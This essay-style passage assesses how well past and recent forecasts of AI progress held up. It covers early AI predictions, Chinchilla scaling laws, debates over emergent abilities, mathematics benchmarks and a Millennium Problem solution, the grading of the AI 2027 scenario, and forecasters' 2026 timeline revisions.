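The dispute about simple general methods depends heavily on memory. Yudkowsky said years later that he had told Hanson that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it, so a simple design could learn many subjects. 1a3orn searched the debate for this remark and could not find it. Yudkowsky did write that a machine able to do biological research as well as people would be able to learn many other jobs, but that claim is about the range of a machine's abilities and could be true of a very complicated design.

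Even Yudkowsky's correct prediction that Cyc would fail was partly luck. He proposed replacing all the English names in Cyc with meaningless labels and seeing what it could still do. He expected it to do almost nothing, because the labels were not connected to the world. Yet a language model also starts with arbitrary numbers in place of words, and it learns how to use them from the contexts in which they appear. The same test might therefore have led him to reject a project that worked.

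### Argument, luck and hindsight

The table grades the main forecasts against the machines of 2026. A dash means that the forecaster made no clear prediction.

| Forecaster | Source of knowledge | Order of abilities | Dealing with people | Source of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | Mostly wrong | Partly right | Mostly wrong | – |
| Dreyfus | Right about rules | Partly right | Wrong | – |
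| Lenat | Wrong | – | – | – |
| Moravec | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right |
| Hanson, if ems had come first | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong |

Of the forecasts in the table, Moravec's is the closest to what was built. He expected robots that would learn from rewards and want to please their owners. But he described four generations of robots, so he had more chances to be right than Lenat did. He also imagined the rewards as built-in feelings, which is quite different from a grader marking a model's answers.

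Most of the forecasts left out the machine's goals, probably because the forecasters assumed a programmer would supply them. Turing's child machine and the theories of instrumental convergence are exceptions. None of the forecasters in the table suggested that people would be able to give a machine a new character by describing that character.

Dreyfus has the strongest claim to have reasoned his way to a correct forecast. He named a method and explained why it would fail, and it failed for that reason. But predicting failure is easier than predicting success, because it doesn't require knowing what will work. Hanson's forecast that designs would converge also rested on a good argument, one that had already worked for other technologies. Simon's forecast about manual work looks more like a good guess.

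Loose wording makes all of these harder to grade. Simon and Newell said that computers could show "intuition, insight, and learning", which critics could call an obvious exaggeration in 1970 and admirers can call prophetic in 2026. One task in the 2016 survey was explaining a machine's moves in a game in a way that feels complete to a layman. In a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, one person thought ChatGPT had this skill because it had explained its moves in a chess game, until it began making impossible ones. The explanations may have felt complete, but they were poor evidence of how the program chose its moves. Because of the word "feels", the forecast can count as correct whether or not such explanations are accurate.

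Small changes in wording can also change the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds that every occupation would be automated only by 2116, although these ought to be nearly the same event.

Luck matters too, because so many people have made predictions. Suppose each of the four questions had three plausible answers and 80 people guessed at random. Each person would have a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four right, but there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them did. Someone looking back would find that person's forecast impressive and might never hear about the other 79. My four questions have a related weakness, because I wrote them in 2026, already knowing which differences turned out to matter.

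A fair test would therefore have to begin before the machines existed. Forecasters would assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers, and judges would later grade the forecasts without knowing who made them. Everyone's forecasts would count, including those of people who dropped out or became obscure. The baseline would be a forecast that future machines will resemble current ones. For machines of 2036, the questions might include whether they keep learning after release, whether they still get most of their knowledge from human text, and whether a short instruction can still change how they behave.

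## Whether growth in computing predicts new abilities

Since 2020, AI researchers have recorded many forecasts before the outcomes were known, as a fair test requires. Some are formulas for how a model improves as its makers spend more on training it. Others are surveys and scenarios that put dates on particular achievements. Most cover only the next few years, so they avoid much of the difficulty that Kahn, Wiener and Kurzweil faced.

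### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and training compute. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 0 if it was 1. A scaling law predicts the average loss over a very large amount of text. This average is Shannon's measure of predictability in different units.

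Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known example at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found that the loss L roughly followed this formula:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is that from the limited amount of text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so for a fixed amount of computing, a larger network must be trained on less text.

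DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a network a quarter of its size, trained on over four times as much text, would perform better for about the same computation. They trained such a network and called it Chinchilla. The table shows what the formula gives for each model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
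|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in one large collection. This was a notable success for the formula, because Chinchilla was more than four times as large as any model used to fit it.

But an earlier scaling law had misled the field. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised that, with ten times as much computation, developers should make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies then built enormous networks and trained each on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had not adjusted its training settings to the length of each run, which distorted the comparison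 between short and long runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are also doubtful. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Its stated precision would have required over 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected constants still supported the advice to increase model size and training text together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this advice depends mainly on the two exponents being nearly equal. Predictions of the loss are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that they got worse as the gap in computation grew between the models used to fit the formula and the model being predicted. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts of technology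 costs also get worse the further they extend.

### Why the loss does not reveal abilities

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out most of what people want to know. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but the average over all tokens falls by only about 0.00005, so nobody could tell from the loss curve that the model had learned arithmetic.

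Chinchilla's exam results show the same problem. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent and Gopher 60. Chinchilla scored higher in anatomy (70 per cent against 56) but lower in college mathematics (32 against 37), although it was slightly better at predicting mathematical text. The mathematics test is short, so the lower score may be due to chance. Either way, DeepMind could not have used the formula to predict which subjects would improve most.

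*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is the classic statement of this contrast. It compares the contrast to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. Its main example is three-digit addition in versions of GPT-3. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of sums right. The 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the full 175-billion version got 80 per cent.

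Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic thought that companies would build larger models without knowing which abilities, including harmful ones, the models would have, because a predictable loss makes the investment look safe. Forecasters can also be wrong about a model that already exists, since some of its abilities may stay hidden until somebody asks for them. The makers of a fantasy game called AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found that they could get it to discuss anything.

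### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Later in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent. By their definition, quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), smaller models lack these abilities and larger models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extending a scaling law from small models. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists some of their examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Models did no better than chance on these tasks up to a certain size and then improved quickly.

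In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the way researchers score a test can create the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the answer. The model's chance of success is then its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
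| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that improves steadily from 0.50 to 0.80 still seems almost unable to do the task. The next, smaller improvement takes it from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some apparent jumps disappeared when they used a measure that gave partial credit.

The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's addition much less surprising. If a sum has a three-digit answer and each digit is equally likely to be right, a model that gets 8 per cent of sums right gets 43 per cent of digits right. The smallest models would get less than 22 per cent of digits right, and the largest would get 93 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the ability no longer seems to appear without warning. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits at once.

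Schaeffer's argument makes sudden abilities less mysterious, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. People who use a model care whether the whole answer is right, so the jump is real for them. To predict it, a forecaster has to know which steps the task needs and measure the model's accuracy on them in advance. Small errors in estimating that accuracy also matter more on longer tasks. Suppose a forecaster expects 99 per cent accuracy per step, but the true figure turns out to be 98. On a ten-step task, the forecast is 90 per cent success and the result is 82, which is tolerable. On a 100-step task, the forecast is 37 per cent and the result is 13.

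Some jumps also remain when the measure changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked the probability that a model gave to a correct answer during training. The probability stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The earlier copy gained the ability when the researchers replaced the weights it gave to the preceding words with those from the later copy. This is good evidence of a sudden change inside the network, but it concerns a single training run, whereas Wei and Schaeffer disagreed about models of different sizes.

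Other jumps come from how people use a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models became much better at adding large numbers when users told them to work step by step. A forecaster who had plotted arithmetic scores against model size would have missed this, because the improvement came from a new way of prompting. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

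### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Researchers have since tried to forecast test scores directly. One common method predicts the loss from training compute, then the score from the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which reviews this work, cites a 2025 finding that accuracy often follows a simple curve when the same team trains all the models in the same way. Comparing different companies' models is harder because training after the main run can change a score substantially without changing the compute spent on that run.

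*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network replaces a fixed formula because no single type of curve fits every task. Performance on some tasks improves steadily as training continues, while on others it levels off, and on a few it gets worse. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

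These impressive results refute any claim that task performance is unpredictable in general. However, the method requires an existing test and a model that has already begun to improve at it, so it cannot be used to identify abilities that nobody has thought to test.

The formula for the loss also covers less of what companies do than it once did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four sources of recent progress: the main training run, reinforcement learning, extra computation while the model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. The variables in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, N and D, describe only the main training run.

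### Mathematics

Mathematics is a good subject for comparing forecasts with results because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and have published lists of unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems.

In the late 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave even odds that AI would solve a math problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem by about 2050. By Todd's account, more than 1,000 researchers answered a similar survey in December 2024, and their median answer was about 2054. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

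So the forecast date moved about four years later when it should have moved much earlier. The shift itself may mean little. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents give only a few dates and probabilities, and that analysts have to make several judgement calls to turn these into one curve. Those choices, or a different mix of respondents, could easily move a median by four years, but they are much less likely to explain an error of 28 years.

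Other forecasters came closer, though not by much.

| Forecaster | Asked | Forecast for a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Even odds by about 2054 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | From October 2024 | Even odds by December 2035 |
| Experts on the LEAP panel | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by the end of 2027 |

LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the same events. Its question was easier than the others because AI only had to assist substantially (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was harder because it required a system that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had answered it.

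The panel's forecast of 10 per cent for 2027 gets a poor Brier score of 0.81. A single score means little, but the panel made the same kind of error on other mathematical questions. A quarter of the experts showed more foresight, putting the chance for 2030 at 50 per cent or more, but anyone relying on the median would have missed their view.

People closer to the subject often forecast no better. Thirteen months before OpenAI's agents solved the problem about the equations of fluid flow, *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) called AI's resolution of major conjectures "a distant prospect". In June 2026, three months before the solution, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results on those equations that seemed to favour a more human approach.

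One mathematician made a much better forecast in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), written after an AI disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician bet that AI would not plateau at proofs a person could reach with a few hints, seeing no reason for that limit to last unless AI searched through possible hints much less efficiently than people do. The bet proved correct within four months. It was partly a forecast of cognitive character, because it rested on an argument about how machines search for proofs, but it covered only a short period.

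### Why so many people missed it

A benchmark called FrontierMath gave some warning. Epoch AI launched it in late 2024 with several hundred advanced problems, and the best models solved about 2 per cent. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who worked on its hardest tier, recalls a feeling that the problems would stay out of reach for years and that no machine would score above 5 per cent. Within months, models solved 10 to 25 per cent. By Todd's figures, they reached 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32 per cent for the end of 2026 and 97 per cent for 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel.

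Todd blames part of this error on thinking in percentage points. When a test is new, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. Forecasters can allow for this by tracking the odds of a correct answer, which can keep growing at a steady rate when the percentage cannot. The odds are 1 to 49 at 2 per cent and 2 to 3 at 40 per cent, so they grew about 33-fold in a year. Another nine months at that rate would multiply them by about 14, to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, compared with the actual figure of 94.

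That calculation uses only two points, and it is easy to pick a successful method once the results are known. Still, it suggests that someone who watched the test closely could have forecast its scores from the end of 2025 onwards. Interpreting those scores would have been harder. FrontierMath's problems have known answers, and Todd expected a larger gap between solving them and having new ideas. This was a reasonable view about the character of the machines, and many mathematicians shared it, but the trend in test scores could not have shown whether it was right.

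A forecaster would also have had to predict how OpenAI would use its model. Based on the figures in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), its agents may have used about a century of machine time on this one problem. Surveys that ask when "AI" will solve a problem leave each respondent to guess how much machine time anyone will devote to it.

Aaronson (2026), an American computer scientist, describes a different kind of error in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Twenty years earlier, he and many colleagues would have said that a machine solving a Millennium problem was a sign that it was time to worry about AI. He complains that people now say they never doubted machines could do it, and name some new feat that would change their minds. Anyone can make this error without noticing, and the only good protection is to write forecasts down.

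### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of its writers checked the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75 per cent. The last row below comes from Todd.

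| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The overall grade depends heavily on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65 per cent by averaging the results within each category before combining the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, as large a change as the later data made. They also could not be sure what one forecast had been, because the group's main calculation differed from its published graph, which contained an error. The length of coding task that models can do grew at 104 per cent of the pace in the calculation, but at only 66 per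 cent of the pace in the graph.

Most of the scenario's qualitative forecasts were on pace. It predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, while coding agents would start to change programmers' work. All of this happened, although programmers gave agents fewer instructions through office chat programs than the scenario had suggested. These forecasts of what AI would be like to work with were more accurate than many of the numerical ones. But the forecasters were grading themselves, they had looked only a few months ahead, and early versions of such agents already existed.

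Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared a wider set of forecasters in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Usual forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
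| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third forecast comes from superforecasters. In the first row, the length of a task is the time a skilled person takes to do it. On a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast that models would score 23 per cent by the end of 2026, well above any group's average forecast. Models reached 53 per cent a year before that date.

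Todd is right about the direction of these errors, but they are not independent, and neither are some of Kurzweil's predictions. When progress in general is faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue are all too low. Shortly before, forecasters had also overestimated progress on a programming benchmark. In a survey of expectations for 2025, respondents predicted a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model got 81. The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

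Vaguer questions are harder to use. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prizewinning novels, outdo any software engineer and develop cures for cancer. A reader objected that this summary misreports the answers. Even if the summary is accurate, nobody has said how to score the forecast if AI does only two of the three.

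The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has a longer record. Each year it makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and later grades them. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 (48 per cent) came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. That success rate is close to the 45 per cent that Kahn and Wiener managed over 33 years. A longer horizon may still make a difference, because forecasters who look only a year ahead can choose more daring and more exact predictions.

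### Trends in combined scores

Averages over many tests have been much steadier than any single ability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied a score that Anthropic uses for its own models, which combines many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR found the score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. Extending the line during either period would have given good forecasts.

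This regularity is the best argument against treating AI progress as a series of surprises. If a company's score has risen by 15 points a year, a forecaster can reasonably predict that next year's models will be better across a wide range of tasks, and roughly how much better. But an average can rise smoothly while its parts do not, as Ganguli and colleagues had said of the loss. The score also began rising faster in 2024, which few people foresaw. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, and were too low.

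The choice of trend matters even over two years. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of task models could do had historically doubled every 210 days, but was doubling every 135 days that year. Over two years, the length would grow 11-fold at the first rate and 42-fold at the second. Even with perfect data up to August 2025, a forecaster would have had to guess which rate would hold.

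### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts several times in 2026, including its forecast for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of this happening, taken from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

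| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's even-odds date |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

Lifland's August forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was January 2030, more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, though they had worked on the same model with the same data. Lifland also gave a 10 per cent chance that the coder would arrive after October 2070.

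In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's combined score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

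The group's model had done badly over just a few months. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. These forecasters work on the question full time and had combined three methods that gave similar dates. They found that agreement somewhat encouraging, but methods can agree because they share an assumption.

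Revising the forecasts was better than ignoring METR's report, but it is worrying that Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier three times in a row. Forecasters who use their evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Three revisions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the group reacted too little to each piece of news, as Todd admits he did in 2025.

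The evidence for the latest revision is also weaker than the reaction to it suggests. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 times, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests are. The public version of the report also omits the evidence for METR's important judgement that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Six years earlier, the median forecast in Cotra's report was the early 2050s, for a less advanced kind of AI.

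The new evidence also did not make the methods agree. Lifland and colleagues' full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027 as the middle date for AI that can replace the best researchers. Simply extending the recent trend gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating from what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. These dates differ by up to sixteen months, even though the forecasters expect the event within about a year.
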